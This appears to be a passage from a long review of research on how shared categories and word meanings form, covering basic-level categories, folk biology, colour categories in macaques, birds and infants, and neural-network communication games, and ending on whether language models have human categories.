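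Their explanation is that people are slightly more likely to suggest some labels than others. Chance largely decides which label wins in a pair, but in a large group a popular label is more likely to gain enough early users for others to adopt it too. A simple vote shows part of the effect. If each person has a 60 per cent chance of favouring a label, it wins a majority in 65 per cent of groups of three, but in about 93 per cent of groups of 51.

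So a weak preference can become a shared convention without a chain of learners, much as it does when Bayesian learners always choose the most likely language. But the experiment doesn't show where the preference came from, because the players already spoke a language with many words for shapes, and those words could have made some labels more popular before the game began.

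## Which categories form without language or teaching?

Adults in naming experiments already speak a language, so evidence of which categories form without one has to come from the things being categorized, from peoples whose languages developed separately, and from infants, animals and simulated learners that start without words.

In 1964 the anthropologist Edmund Leach wrote that a young child perceives the world as a continuum, and that adults teach the child to divide it into named things. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, replied that this view would be reasonable only if every feature in the world were equally likely to occur with every other.

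### Features that occur together

A creature can have or lack feathers, wings and a beak, which allows eight combinations. Feathered creatures nearly always have wings and a beak, and several of the other combinations hardly occur. Someone who groups feathered creatures together can therefore predict a good deal about a new one at a glance. If all eight combinations were equally common, a child who noticed feathers would learn nothing about wings.

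The same object belongs to narrow and broad categories, such as *kitchen chair*, *chair* and *furniture*. Rosch and colleagues argued that one level, which they called basic, follows the natural bundles of features best. Their measure was cue validity, or how reliably a feature indicates a category. The total for a category $C$ is

$$V(C) = \sum_{x} P(C \mid x)$$

where the sum covers the features $x$ that all or most members of $C$ share.

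A category's score depends on the features that all its members share. For each of these features, we take the fraction of things with the feature that belong to the category, then add up the fractions. In a house that contains only kitchen chairs, armchairs, kitchen tables and desks, in equal numbers, everything has legs, but only the chairs have a seat and a back. *Furniture* scores 1, because legs are the only feature all furniture shares, and everything with legs is furniture. *Chair* scores 2.5, because half the things with legs are chairs, and so is everything with a seat or a back. *Kitchen chair* scores 1.25, because armchairs have the same features, which halves each fraction. *Chair* would no longer score highest if we also counted features that only some members have, because seats and backs would then raise the score of *furniture* to 3.

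To test the idea, Rosch and colleagues asked 200 students to list the features of things such as tools, hammers and claw hammers. They also recorded how people move when they use objects, measured how much the objects' outlines overlap, and tested whether people could recognise an average of several outlines. By all four measures, basic categories were the broadest ones whose members had much in common. Children also sorted and named things by basic category first.

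These results don't separate the world's influence on categories from people's. The students listed features for English nouns, so they started with groups that already existed in English, although the researchers checked the lists by asking people about objects they could see. Some of the features also depend on the human body, since a chair is only good for sitting on if your body bends in the right places. People also make furniture and tools, like household containers, with categories already in mind, so wild plants and animals are a better test.

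### Names for plants and animals

*The Evolution of Inclusive Folk-Biological Labels and the Cultural Maintenance of Meaning* (Hong, 2023) reviews research on how different peoples classify living things. In 1973 the anthropologist Brent Berlin and his colleagues proposed that these classifications have up to five ranks. *Animal* and *plant* are at the top, followed by broad forms such as *bird* and *tree*. Most names belong to the next rank, which includes *oak* and *maple* and roughly matches biologists' species or genera. Later fieldwork supported the special status of this rank, so peoples with unrelated languages seem to name similar kinds.

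This match with biology is good evidence that the categories come from the world. Members of a species share many features because they share ancestors, and there are no animals halfway between a bear and a pig. Rosch and colleagues were more cautious about the early work. They pointed out that ethnographers usually mentioned only a few features that occurred together, and that the ethnographers identified the natural groups by their place in the naming system instead of testing how people thought about them.

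People's interests also affect which kinds get names. The Tzeltal, a Maya people of southern Mexico, pay little attention to butterflies and moths but have detailed names for their caterpillars, some of which are edible or attack crops. A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes belong to the same species, so differences between species can't explain why only the caterpillars have detailed names.

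Features come in bundles at several levels, and a person's knowledge and experience also influence which level they notice most. For Maya people in lowland Guatemala, the most prominent categories are at the level of species or genera, whereas students at Berkeley seem to favour broader ones such as *tree* and *fish*, perhaps because they know less about living things. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts used narrow names in their own field as often as basic ones, and placed things in narrow categories as fast as in basic ones.

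Speakers of the same language agree less about the broadest categories. Hong showed pictures of animals to 10 to 25 people in each of 23 language communities in southwest China and asked whether each animal belonged under a particular word. People agreed on the names of specific animals, but in every community except the Mandarin speakers, they disagreed about what the broadest word for animals covered. Among Yi speakers in one town in Sichuan, 42 per cent applied *nibuhibu* to all animals, 33 per cent to mammals and birds but not to insects and worms, and 25 per cent only to mammals.

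People in that town generally accepted or rejected a whole group at once, and no one included mammals and insects but left out birds. They seem to have had much the same groups in mind but disagreed about how many of them the word covered.

Hong argues that schools and religions keep the broadest words stable by giving people clear occasions to learn them. Everyday conversation is mostly about particular animals, such as dangerous bears or inedible spiders, and rarely about what bears and spiders have in common. Biology lessons and creation stories discuss them as one group. The Mandarin word *dongwu* covers all animals, and many people said they had learned it at school.

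Christian missionaries created something close to a natural experiment when they coined a Lisu phrase for all animals, *huashihuazhi*, which literally means "all kinds of meat". In Fugong, where Christianity is strong, 18 of 22 people knew the phrase, and 14 of them gave it the broad meaning. In Liukuzhen, which is about 130 kilometres away and has few churches, only two of 18 people knew it.

So a religious community can keep a broad word in use. The evidence about schooling is weaker. Hong scored each person's broadest word from one to three, according to how many groups of animals it covered, and people in communities influenced by school or religion scored about one point higher. But only two communities, Mandarin speakers and the Lisu of Fugong, counted as influenced, so some other difference between them and the rest could explain the result. Individuals' years of schooling had no significant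 effect on their scores.

People can also have a concept without a word for it. Ancient Egyptian had no general word for animals, but its writing system marked the names of animals with a special sign. Hong also cites evidence that eight-month-old infants distinguish animals from other objects and expect animals to have something inside them. School and religion may therefore determine what a word covers without creating the concept.

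### Agents that watch and agents that talk

Species have gaps between them, but colours vary continuously from blue to green. In *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, Steels and Belpaeme (2005) used simulated agents to explore how a population could still come to share colour categories. All the agents had the same model of human colour vision and the same kind of neural network for forming categories.

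The researchers compared three ways for agents to acquire colour categories. Some agents inherited categories that evolved by selection over many generations. Others formed categories individually from the colours they saw. A third group did this too, but also talked to each other. One agent named a colour, another guessed which colour it meant, and they used the result to adjust both their categories and their words.

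The agents that only observed learned to tell colours apart, but their categories differed too much for reliable communication. Either inheritance or conversation could produce shared categories. Steels and Belpaeme didn't claim to know which of these explains human colour words. They concluded that a population can settle on shared categories only if communication adds its own constraints to those of the body and the environment.

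These results apply to agents that are simpler than people in some ways. Jameson's commentary, *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, objects that the model leaves out much of the variation in how people see and categorise colours. Another commentary, *Learning Color Words Is Slow* (2005), argues that the guessing game makes the agents learn words faster than children do.

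### Do macaques share colour categories?

Macaques have nearly the same colour vision as people but no language. If vision were enough to produce shared colour categories, macaques should have them too. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The origin of color categories*, using four macaques and 64 colours evenly spaced around a circle of hues. A monkey saw a coloured disc for three quarters of a second and, after a short delay, four discs, one of which exactly matched the first. It chose a disc by looking at it, and got a drink only if it chose the match. The four monkeys completed 209,456 trials.

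The researchers were mainly interested in the monkeys' mistakes. If a monkey has a category centred on a particular teal, it should tend to remember nearby colours as closer to that teal than they were. A first analysis found such biases towards two colours, a peach and a teal. English speakers doing a similar task show about four such biases.

But biases like these could also come from the researchers' choice of colours. Garside and colleagues used a standard colour space, CIELUV, in which equal distances are meant to look equally different but don't always. If the colours near teal are closer together than they should be, a monkey has more chances to make a near miss on that side, so its errors will lean towards teal even if it has no category there.

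Mistakes between neighbouring colours can distinguish these explanations. If there is a category, a monkey should mistake the outer colour for the more central one more often than the reverse. If the spacing is uneven, both mistakes should be equally common. The researchers fitted models of both kinds to the monkeys' data and to data from an earlier experiment with people. The table shows each model's AIC, a standard score that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. Scores are comparable only within a column.

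| Model | Monkeys | People |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 199,397 | 76,563 |
| Colour categories | 198,005 | 74,864 |
| Uneven spacing | 196,792 | 75,585 |

Uneven spacing best explained the monkeys' errors, and categories the people's. Garside and colleagues concluded that macaques have no shared colour categories and that language may explain why people do.

One monkey also had a bias towards pea green, with the lopsided pattern of errors that a category should produce. The researchers took this as evidence that monkeys can form their own colour categories and that the test would have detected shared ones. The inference is reasonable, but it depends heavily on one monkey, and uneven spacing still gave the best overall fit to that monkey's data.

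The human data are also imperfect for this comparison. The people spoke English and chose from a continuous ring of colours, without the rewards the monkeys received. Garside and colleagues also gave people the monkeys' version online and found a similar number of biases, but they had too little data per person to fit the models individually. The categories they found in people were roughly pink, orange, green and blue. As *Swiping colors in virtual reality* points out, these don't match earlier results from the World Color Survey, so the task may not measure quite the same thing as colour naming.

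### Colours that matter to an animal

Garside and colleagues suggested that people might share colour categories because the same colours are useful to them. Feibes, Loggia and colleagues (2026), in *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, tested the effect of usefulness by training two macaques for nine years. The monkeys learned which colours went with which shapes in a set of twelve objects, in six evenly spaced hues at two levels of brightness. They then completed 75,355 and 55,104 trials of a matching task with 83 colours. Each monkey showed between four and six biases, compared with two in animals without this training.

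This is some evidence that experience can create colour categories without language. However, the analysis that separated categories from uneven spacing in the earlier study was inconclusive this time. The two monkeys' biases were also in somewhat different places, even though both had trained on the same objects. Shared experience doesn't seem to have been enough to give them the same biases, although two animals are too few to settle the question.

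Wild animals also treat some colours as categories. In *The biological bases of colour categorisation*, Siuda-Krzywicka, Boros and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers put artificially coloured eggs in the nests of blackbirds and American robins. The birds mostly threw out eggs on the brown side of a sharp boundary, where the eggs of brood parasites fall, but tolerated eggs that were more blue-green than their own. In another study, female zebra finches, which prefer males with red beaks, responded to a sharp boundary between orange and red.

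A whole bird species can evidently share a colour boundary without language. But these boundaries help the birds with particular problems, such as recognising a parasite's egg, and don't divide the whole range of colours into categories. Other tasks might produce broader systems. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* describes colour categories that arose in a network trained to recognise objects rather than to categorise colours.

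Studies of other primates are harder to interpret. Baboons did not respond categorically to plain patches of colour, but the patches had no meaning for them, and the researchers had used a colour scale designed for human eyes. Chimpanzees learned symbols for colours and extended them to new shades much as people do, but only after extensive training. A chimpanzee with little symbol training generalised much less than one with years of it.

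### Infants before they can speak

Human infants seem to have colour categories that they didn't learn from words. Skelton and colleagues tested 179 infants aged four to six months in *Biological origins of color categorization* (2017). Each infant saw one colour repeatedly and then beside a new one. Infants tend to look longer at new things, so if they looked longer at the new colour, they must have noticed and remembered the difference. According to *Infants look longer at colours that adults like*, which reanalysed the data, separate groups of infants saw 13 pairs of hues.

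The infants responded as if the colours belonged to five groups: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They looked longer at a new colour from a different group but showed no significant preference for one from the same group. In another task, they responded to differences within a group, so they could see those differences.

Garside and colleagues object that infants several months old have already seen a lot of their culture, including its toys and clothes. That is true, but the infants' categories didn't fully match the English colour words of the adults around them. They were closer to the divisions common across the languages of the World Color Survey, which would be surprising if the infants had learned them from English speakers.

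Skelton and colleagues also found that several of the infants' boundaries were close to the axes that early stages of the visual system use to compare signals from the eye's three types of cone cell. This suggests that some of the boundaries come from the body. But Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues note that these axes don't explain most adult colour categories, and that the infant study used colours too far apart to compare the boundaries precisely.

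Infants can also look longer at things they find striking or pleasant, so looking times don't measure categories directly. Brain measurements provide some further evidence. Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, showed infants aged five to seven months either green alternating with blue or two alternating shades of green. Green and blue produced a stronger response in both hemispheres, even though the colours in each pair were equally far apart in a standard colour space. But the boundary between green and blue lies close to one of the axes along which early vision encodes colour, so the infants may have just been more sensitive to that difference.

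The infant and macaque results could be reconciled by treating the infants' boundaries as a starting point. Maule and Franklin (2019), in *Color categorization in infants*, suggest that adults' colour words may form around breaks already present in infants' perception. Monkeys might share some of this starting point. In Garside and colleagues' experiment, monkeys and people both tended to make errors away from the two ends of one axis of early vision. The macaques still showed no shared categories, but their task was very different from the infant studies, which measured gaze. A fair comparison would require infants and macaques to do the same task.

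### Sorting pictures without words

A picture of an animal gives a monkey much more information to sort by than a patch of colour does. In *A battery of image classification challenges*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught three macaques to sort pictures by rules such as animate or inanimate, natural or artificial, and mammal or non-mammal. The monkeys dragged each picture to one of two boxes and got juice for choosing the right one. They completed about 315,000 trials in total.

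Testing a monkey on pictures it hasn't seen before shows which rule it has learned. In *Visual Categorization*, Wang gives the example of a learner that has put a flamingo in one group and a tuna in another. The rule could be "bird or fish" or "flies or swims". Where the learner puts a penguin shows which rule it is using, because a penguin is a bird that swims.

The monkeys reached about 90 per cent correct on the animate–inanimate rule in less than a week. In a larger test with three rules, they sorted 75 to 93 per cent of new pictures correctly. They generally did about as well with kinds of object they hadn't seen in training as with new pictures of familiar kinds. They could also sort silhouettes, cartoons and grey pictures, so they weren't relying on a single clue such as colour. They had trouble with atypical examples, including a coiled snake and a roast chicken, which was classed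 as inanimate.

Zhang and colleagues also assigned kinds of object to the two boxes at random. The monkeys learned these arbitrary groups more slowly and did worse with new pictures of the same kinds. Since the rewards were the same, the difference suggests that the ordinary categories had visible structure that made them easier to learn.

The monkeys failed with rules based on less visible connections. When separating objects related to fire from objects related to water, they got 46 to 64 per cent of new pictures right, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They also did no better than chance at separating Western from Eastern objects, such as Easter eggs from mooncakes. People were nearly perfect at every rule.

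The researchers then compared the monkeys and people with neural networks, based on their success on each picture across all the rules. The monkeys were most like networks trained on images without language, while people were most like networks such as CLIP, which had learned to match images with text. Wenjie, Henderson and colleagues compared over 200 networks in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025) and found that monkeys and networks both became less like human adults as tasks became more abstract.

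The comparison is only indirect evidence that language gives people different categories. People made so few mistakes that a network could look more human just by being more accurate, and CLIP did better than the image-only networks on the two hardest rules. People can also learn about mooncakes by eating them at festivals, so their advantage may not come only from language. One of the study's reviewers also pointed out that monkeys and people may be using different rules even when they sort pictures the same way.

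The monkeys were taught, in a sense, because they could tell from the juice whether each answer was right. The experiment therefore identifies categories they can learn by looking and getting feedback, but they might not form the same categories without feedback.

### Squares and right angles

Geometry had seemed to separate people from other primates more sharply. In 2021, Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues had people and baboons pick the odd one out among six four-sided shapes. People did better with regular shapes, such as squares, but baboons did not. The researchers proposed that only humans represent shapes by combining symbols for properties such as equal sides and right angles.

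Li, Boni and colleagues (2026) dispute this claim in *Continuity in geometric intuition between humans and monkeys*. They tested four macaques, four baboons, American preschoolers and Tsimane' adults in Bolivia, who averaged about two years of schooling. Each participant saw a shape, then chose its match from two smaller shapes. After learning the task with six shapes, they saw new ones, including squares, parallelograms and irregular four-sided shapes.

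The researchers estimated how strongly two kinds of similarity influenced people's and monkeys' choices. They measured visual similarity using a late layer of a neural network modelled on the primate visual system. The second measure was similarity on five properties: equal sides, equal angles, parallel sides, right angles and symmetry. They also reanalysed data from the 2021 study. In the table, a weight of zero means that a measure had no influence.

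| Task | Group | Visual similarity | Geometric properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Monkeys | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Matching | Preschoolers | 2.95 | 0.89 |
| Matching | Tsimane' adults | 3.77 | 0.51 |
| Odd one out | Baboons | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Odd one out | Preschoolers | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Odd one out | Himba adults | 0.35 | 1.06 |

The weights in the last column suggest that monkeys also use geometric properties. The monkeys' weights would be about zero if only humans did, but the baboons' weight was close to the preschoolers' in the odd-one-out task, and the monkeys' was close to the Tsimane' adults' in the matching task. Li and colleagues conclude that monkeys and people differ in degree, though some of the differences are large. In the matching task, visual similarity influenced the adults' choices about five times as strongly as it influenced the monkeys'.

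They also question whether the list of properties describes how anyone recognises shapes. Rotating a shape doesn't change its right angles, so an animal that recognises rotated shapes may appear to use the list even if it doesn't. When Li and colleagues corrected the visual measure for rotation, it explained choices in the odd-one-out task nearly as well as the list did. In the matching task, the weight of geometric properties in the monkeys' choices rose from 0.50 to 1.40 when the monkeys had to match rotated shapes.

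This weakens the argument that people need a special symbolic code to recognise regular shapes. But the monkeys were matching individual shapes and didn't have to group different squares together, so it doesn't show that they have a category of squares.

### Where agreement needs other people

The world probably shapes concepts of specific kinds of animals and plants more than teaching does. These kinds differ in many features at once, and peoples with unrelated languages tend to name them at a similar level of generality. The visual system that humans share with other primates may also be enough for noticing regularities in shape. People may still need school or religion to agree on how much a word like *animal* covers.

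Colour categories depend more on body and language together. Early vision may make some boundaries more likely than others, which would help explain why infants' categories resemble common colour vocabularies. But many ways of dividing a continuous range are workable, and individual monkeys seem able to settle on different ones. Communication gives people a reason to choose the same one, although the macaque experiments can't rule out explanations based on other differences between people and monkeys.

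Some categories depend on facts that nobody can see in the things themselves. A child can't tell by looking which festival a mooncake belongs to, or whether an old woman is her maternal or paternal grandmother. She has to learn such facts, as well as the words, from other people.

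## What happens when artificial agents have to teach one another?

A child has to learn words from other people because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) treats this as one of three limits that shape human thought. The other two are limited time, since a lifetime of experience is much less than a million hours, and limited computation, since each person has only one brain.

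Griffiths explains several features of human intelligence as ways of coping with these limits. People need strong priors because they have to learn from few examples. They break problems into parts because they can't work out everything at once, and they teach and use language because they can't share what they know directly. A computer can solve any scrambled Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the answer in an enormous table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet. Griffiths uses this example to illustrate limited computation, but the booklet is also much easier to teach than the table.

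### Which limits do machines have?

Developers trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on more than 400 billion words and pieces of words. Griffiths calculates that a person speaking at 150 words a minute would need over 5,000 years to say that much. Engineers can also copy a trained network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, giving a second network the same knowledge without teaching it. And networks can exchange their internal states, which carry far more detail than words.

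| Limit | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Less than a million hours | Can equal many human lifetimes, but is still finite |
| Computation | One brain each | Developers can add machines, but each network is finite |
| Passing on knowledge | Only through behaviour, such as speech | By copying weights, or by training on another system's output |
| Messages | Words, gestures and pictures | Words or internal states |

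Griffiths expects artificial systems to be more like people when they face the same limits, such as having to learn a user's habits from a few examples, and to lack some human traits when they don't.

No training set covers every possible case, so every network still has to generalise, and its weights can store only a limited amount. Copying weights works only between networks of the same design, so a model with a new design has to learn from data. Developers often include text written by older models in that data. Learning from this text is iterated learning, although with far more examples than a child gets.

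Because these limits are optional for machines, researchers can add or remove them one at a time and see how the machines' categories change.

### A guessing game

Most of these experiments use a game for two neural networks. *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (Li and Bowling, 2019) uses a version with 32 objects, in eight colours and four shapes. The speaker network receives one of them, such as a red star, and sends two letters from an alphabet of eight. The letters have no meaning at the start. The listener network receives the letters along with five objects and picks one. If it picks the red star, both networks get a reward of 1, and otherwise nothing. An algorithm then adjusts both networks to make rewarded choices more likely. At first the listener guesses and is right about one time in five, but by the end of training, pairs succeed about 97 per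 cent of the time.

The reward doesn't favour codes that people would find sensible. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, used a similar game with eight colours and eight shapes. With 64 objects and 64 two-letter messages, there are $64!$ ways to give every object its own message, or about $10^{89}$. Only

$$2 \times (8!)^2 \approx 3.3 \text{ billion}$$

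of these use one letter for colour and the other for shape. All the rest work equally well in the game, so a pair of networks is very unlikely to find a regular code by chance.

Early experiments confirmed that networks could communicate well without anything like a human language. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), one network asked questions about an object that only the other could see. When each had 64 words, the answering network mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of words. This code worked nearly perfectly for familiar objects, but only 25.6 per cent of the time for new combinations of colour, shape and style. The networks developed separate words for each feature only after the researchers cut the answering network's vocabulary to four words and erased its memory between questions.

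*Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019) describes another difference. Human languages tend to have short words for common things, but the networks used longer messages for the things they mentioned most. Long words take people more effort to produce, whereas the networks had no reason to keep messages short. When the researchers added a penalty for long messages from the speaker, the codes became efficient.

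### Replacing the listener

Li and Bowling suspected that codes would become more regular if the speaker had to keep teaching them to newcomers. They first checked that regular codes are easier to teach. New listeners learned a code with one letter for colour and one for shape much faster than the same code with its messages shuffled among the objects.

They then trained one speaker with 50 listeners in turn, replacing the listener with an untrained network after every 6,000 training steps. In a comparison group, the speaker kept the same listener for all 300,000 steps. They measured regularity by topographic similarity, the correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ. A perfectly regular code scores 1. The measure is based on the same idea as the test of structure in the 2008 experiment with people.

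Topographic similarity rose to 0.59 with new listeners and fell to 0.51 with a single listener. Li and Bowling ran each version 1,000 times, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. But it is small, and the average code was still far from regular.

The researchers expected a stronger effect with several listeners of different ages, but it was weaker. When they gave the speaker ten listeners and replaced them at different times, topographic similarity stayed at about 0.56. When they replaced all ten at once, it rose to 0.59. A likely reason is that with gradual replacement, most listeners already know the code, so the speaker loses little by keeping the code's oddities. Human communities also replace their members gradually, so replacing all the listeners at once is less realistic, even though it produced the larger effect.

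### Teaching a new speaker

In Li and Bowling's experiment the speaker never had to learn from anyone, so the code didn't pass from one speaker to the next as it does in iterated learning. Ren and colleagues replaced both networks in each of 80 generations. The new speaker first trained for a limited time on messages from the old speaker, and then the new listener trained with the new speaker. Next, the two played the game together, which removed ambiguous messages. Finally, the speaker named the objects to provide training data for its successor.

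Topographic similarity stayed at about 0.3 without replacement but rose above 0.9 with it under the best settings. Replacement also made the codes work better for new objects, and most of this benefit came from teaching new speakers. When the researchers held back eight of the 64 objects, pairs that had never been replaced succeeded with 14 per cent of them. The figure was 9 per cent when only the listener was new in each generation, 60 per cent when only the speaker was, and 85 per cent when both were.

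The old speaker could name every object for the new one, but Ren and colleagues limited the new one's training time. Networks learn regular codes faster than irregular ones. Suppose the word for a blue circle is *ab*. Training the speaker to say *ab* also makes it more likely to start its word for a blue box with *a*, because the two objects are similar inputs. This helps if *a* means blue, but interferes if the box has an unrelated name. A network therefore learns the regular parts of a code before the exceptions, so if training stops early, the new speaker's code is more regular than the one it was taught.

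The table shows the last ten generations for different amounts of training on the old speaker's messages.

| Training rounds for the new speaker | Topographic similarity | Average success in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 29% |
| 200 | 0.71 | 83% |
| 400 | 0.84 | 93% |
| 1,500 | 0.94 | 96% |
| 3,000 | 0.93 | 96% |
| 8,000 | 0.84 | 95% |

With 100 rounds, the new speaker learned almost nothing, so each generation more or less started over. With 8,000 rounds, it also learned many of the old code's exceptions, although the code still became far more regular than without replacement.

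These networks received colour and shape as separate inputs, so the researchers had already divided up the objects for the learners, as with the 27 pictures in the 2008 study. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) shows how much the input format can matter. Its networks described how many objects of two kinds were present. Regular codes became dominant when the input gave the two numbers one after the other, and a fairly regular code developed from images, but none developed when the objects came as a "bag". Iterated learning usually increases topographic similarity, but *Toward the Emergence of Quantifiers* (2021), a master's thesis from the University of Washington, found no increase.

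### Passing on pictures instead of messages

Newer work starts from images, where the features aren't separated beforehand. In *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) had a speaker describe a picture of a coloured shape in a room, and a listener redraw it from the description. The pictures varied in six ways, including the colour of the floor and the size of the shape.

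In the usual method, a new speaker learns to copy the old speaker's messages. Elberg and colleagues instead required only that the new speaker send messages from which the old listener would draw the same picture. They call this a tighter bottleneck because the new speaker has less information about the old code. It limits what each example reveals, whereas the transmission bottleneck in human chains limits the number of examples. It also gives the new speaker more freedom, because any message that leads to the right picture is acceptable.

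They added two further pressures. The listener had to redraw the picture after every symbol, which rewarded speakers for giving useful information early, and new speakers had to make their messages as different from one another as possible.

| Training method | Topographic similarity, shapes | Topographic similarity, robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| No new generations | 0.244 | 0.133 |
| New speaker copies messages | 0.257 | 0.135 |
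| New speaker reproduces final picture | 0.283 | 0.156 |
| Final picture plus both other pressures | 0.292 | 0.153 |

The second set of pictures showed a robot arm holding objects. Ordinary copying made almost no difference to the codes for these pictures, and even the best method left both codes fairly irregular. The contrast with Ren and colleagues' scores above 0.9 is only a rough guide, because the games differ in many ways, but it suggests that teaching organises a code much more when the learner already has the right features.

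### Three hundred generations of quantifiers

The codes described so far name objects, but a similar process can shape the meaning of a single word. Quantifiers such as *many* and *few* support inference in one direction, a property linguists call monotonicity, while "an even number of" does not. *Monotone Quantifiers Emerge via Iterated Learning* (Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2021) tested whether chains of networks would turn random meanings into monotone ones.

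Each chain had 300 generations of ten networks. Each new network trained on a sample of situations, labelled with its parent's judgements of whether a quantifier was true in each, and then judged situations for its own children. The sample size was the transmission bottleneck. The first generation had random meanings, which are almost never close to monotone. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report in their review that average monotonicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose nearly to 1 under many settings. It also rose in a second version, in which the networks could not keep track of individual objects.

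Monotone meanings did not evolve when the networks had too little data or too much. With plenty of data, a network can copy even a random meaning. With very little, it mostly keeps the random behaviour it had before training, so each generation starts almost from nothing. Carcassi and colleagues contrast this with Bayesian learners that prefer languages with short descriptions and so choose a simple one when they have few examples.

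This matters when comparing people and machines, because a narrower bottleneck can have opposite effects on different learners. In Dowman and colleagues' model, regular languages did best when learners saw only three examples. In these simulations and in Ren and colleagues' game, a network needed enough training to find a pattern but not enough to copy the exceptions.

Networks and people seem to find some of the same meanings easy to learn. In the studies that Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik review, networks learned "at least 4" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", and adults learned "at least 3" better than "an even number of". The adults already spoke a language full of monotone quantifiers, but the networks began with no language, so the networks' preference must come from how they learn and how the researchers presented the situations.

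### Colour names without generations

In all these experiments, new learners replaced old ones, but *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) kept the same two networks throughout. One network, the speaker, saw one of the 330 color chips from the World Color Survey and sent a single word to the other, the listener, which then had to choose between that chip and another. The speaker had 1,024 words available, enough to give every chip its own name. The networks played until their performance stopped improving, which took about six million rounds on average.

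The vocabularies from all 60 successful games were close to the Information Bottleneck limit. Their complexity ranged from about 0.84 to 2.8 bits, almost the same range as the survey's languages. Games that required finer distinctions tended to produce more complex vocabularies, but the effect was small. Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, had already obtained near-optimal colour names using two networks and a different game.

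The networks kept their vocabularies simple even though more complex ones would have won more rounds. Chaabouni and colleagues showed this by building vocabularies with a standard clustering method that groups similar colours. Some of these allowed perfect play, but they needed between 3.1 and 5.4 bits, depending on the game. The networks' most successful vocabularies needed only 2.2 to 2.7 bits and failed in about 1 to 5 per cent of rounds.

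The researchers suspected that this came from having to send one whole word at a time, so they let the speaker send a blend of words during training. A blend that is mostly one word and partly another can indicate a colour between two categories, so the networks rely less on each word alone. The more blending they allowed, the more complex the vocabularies became. With the most blending, the vocabularies were also clearly less efficient. Making the networks smaller didn't simplify the vocabularies. When the speaker had to send whole words, larger speakers produced simpler vocabularies.

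This is good evidence that a narrow channel can produce some of the effects that other researchers attribute to teaching. The two networks developed a small, efficient set of colour names even though neither was ever replaced by a new learner, and they did so less well when the channel was wider.

The networks, however, received colours as positions in CIELAB, so human judgements of similarity were present from the start. The researchers analysed only games that reached at least 95 per cent success, which excluded many games with a strict one-word channel. They also tested every vocabulary with whole words, even after training with blends. The results therefore don't show how networks would divide up colours if they never had to use words.

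An efficient vocabulary also doesn't have to be a human one. Carlsson and colleagues suggest this may explain why Chaabouni and colleagues' networks were so efficient yet still differed from people.

### Colour categories that scattered

In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (April 2026), Zhang, Ürker and colleagues tested whether conversation would preserve the human colour words that networks had already learned. They first trained the networks on about 12,400 colour descriptions by English speakers. The networks then played a game in which the speaker named one of three colours and the listener had to find it. The reward in this game depended only on whether the listener chose correctly.

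Playing the game made communication more accurate, raising success from 87 to 94 per cent, but it broke up the colour categories. A word like *green* could end up covering scattered patches of colour space. The researchers measured this with the score

$$\text{convexity} = \frac{\text{size of the category}}{\text{size of the smallest convex region that contains it}}$$

averaged over all the words. After the English training, the networks scored 0.60. After the game, they scored 0.24.

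Two networks that only play with each other can use *green* oddly without doing any worse at the game, so Zhang and colleagues had the speaker play with 30 listeners, one after another. Each listener had learned from the English descriptions but had never played with this speaker. The researchers also repeated the examples of rare colour words until each word had at least 100, in case the categories had broken up because the networks had never learned them properly.

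| Training | Colour words in use | Convexity | Distance from English categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| English descriptions only | 13.6 | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| Game with one listener | 31.8 | 0.24 | 39.7 |
| Game with one listener, repeated rare words | 39.0 | 0.22 | 35.1 |
| Game with 30 listeners | 21.7 | 0.31 | 49.2 |
| Game with 30 listeners, repeated rare words | 29.7 | 0.37 | 37.7 |
| English speakers | 49.0 | 0.32 | – |

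Having more listeners made the categories more compact, much as new listeners made Li and Bowling's codes more regular. Zhang and colleagues judged the combination of 30 listeners and repeated rare words the most human-like overall, though it wasn't the closest on every measure. English speakers scored only 0.32 for convexity, so a more convex vocabulary isn't always more human-like.

The last column shows that when rare words were not repeated, a speaker with 30 listeners ended up further from English than a speaker with one. This was less expected, because every new listener started with English colour words, which should have discouraged the speaker from drifting away from them. Repeating the rare words reduced the distance however many listeners there were, and the distance fell to about 28 in each case when the researchers raised the minimum from 100 examples to 200.

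## Do language models have human categories, and where did they get them?

Zhang and colleagues gave their networks English colour words before the game began. A large language model gets much more human language. It is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, using a large share of what people have published online. The words in that text already sort things into categories, such as jars and bottles, aunts and cousins, or blue and green. Generations of speakers shaped those words by learning and teaching them, so a model can learn the resulting categories without going through that process itself.

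This makes it hard to use language models to test where categories come from. If a model uses *green* for the same colours as an English speaker does, it may generalise the way people do, or it may have learned the boundary from English text. Researchers can only distinguish these explanations by using categories that no text contains or by controlling the model's training text.

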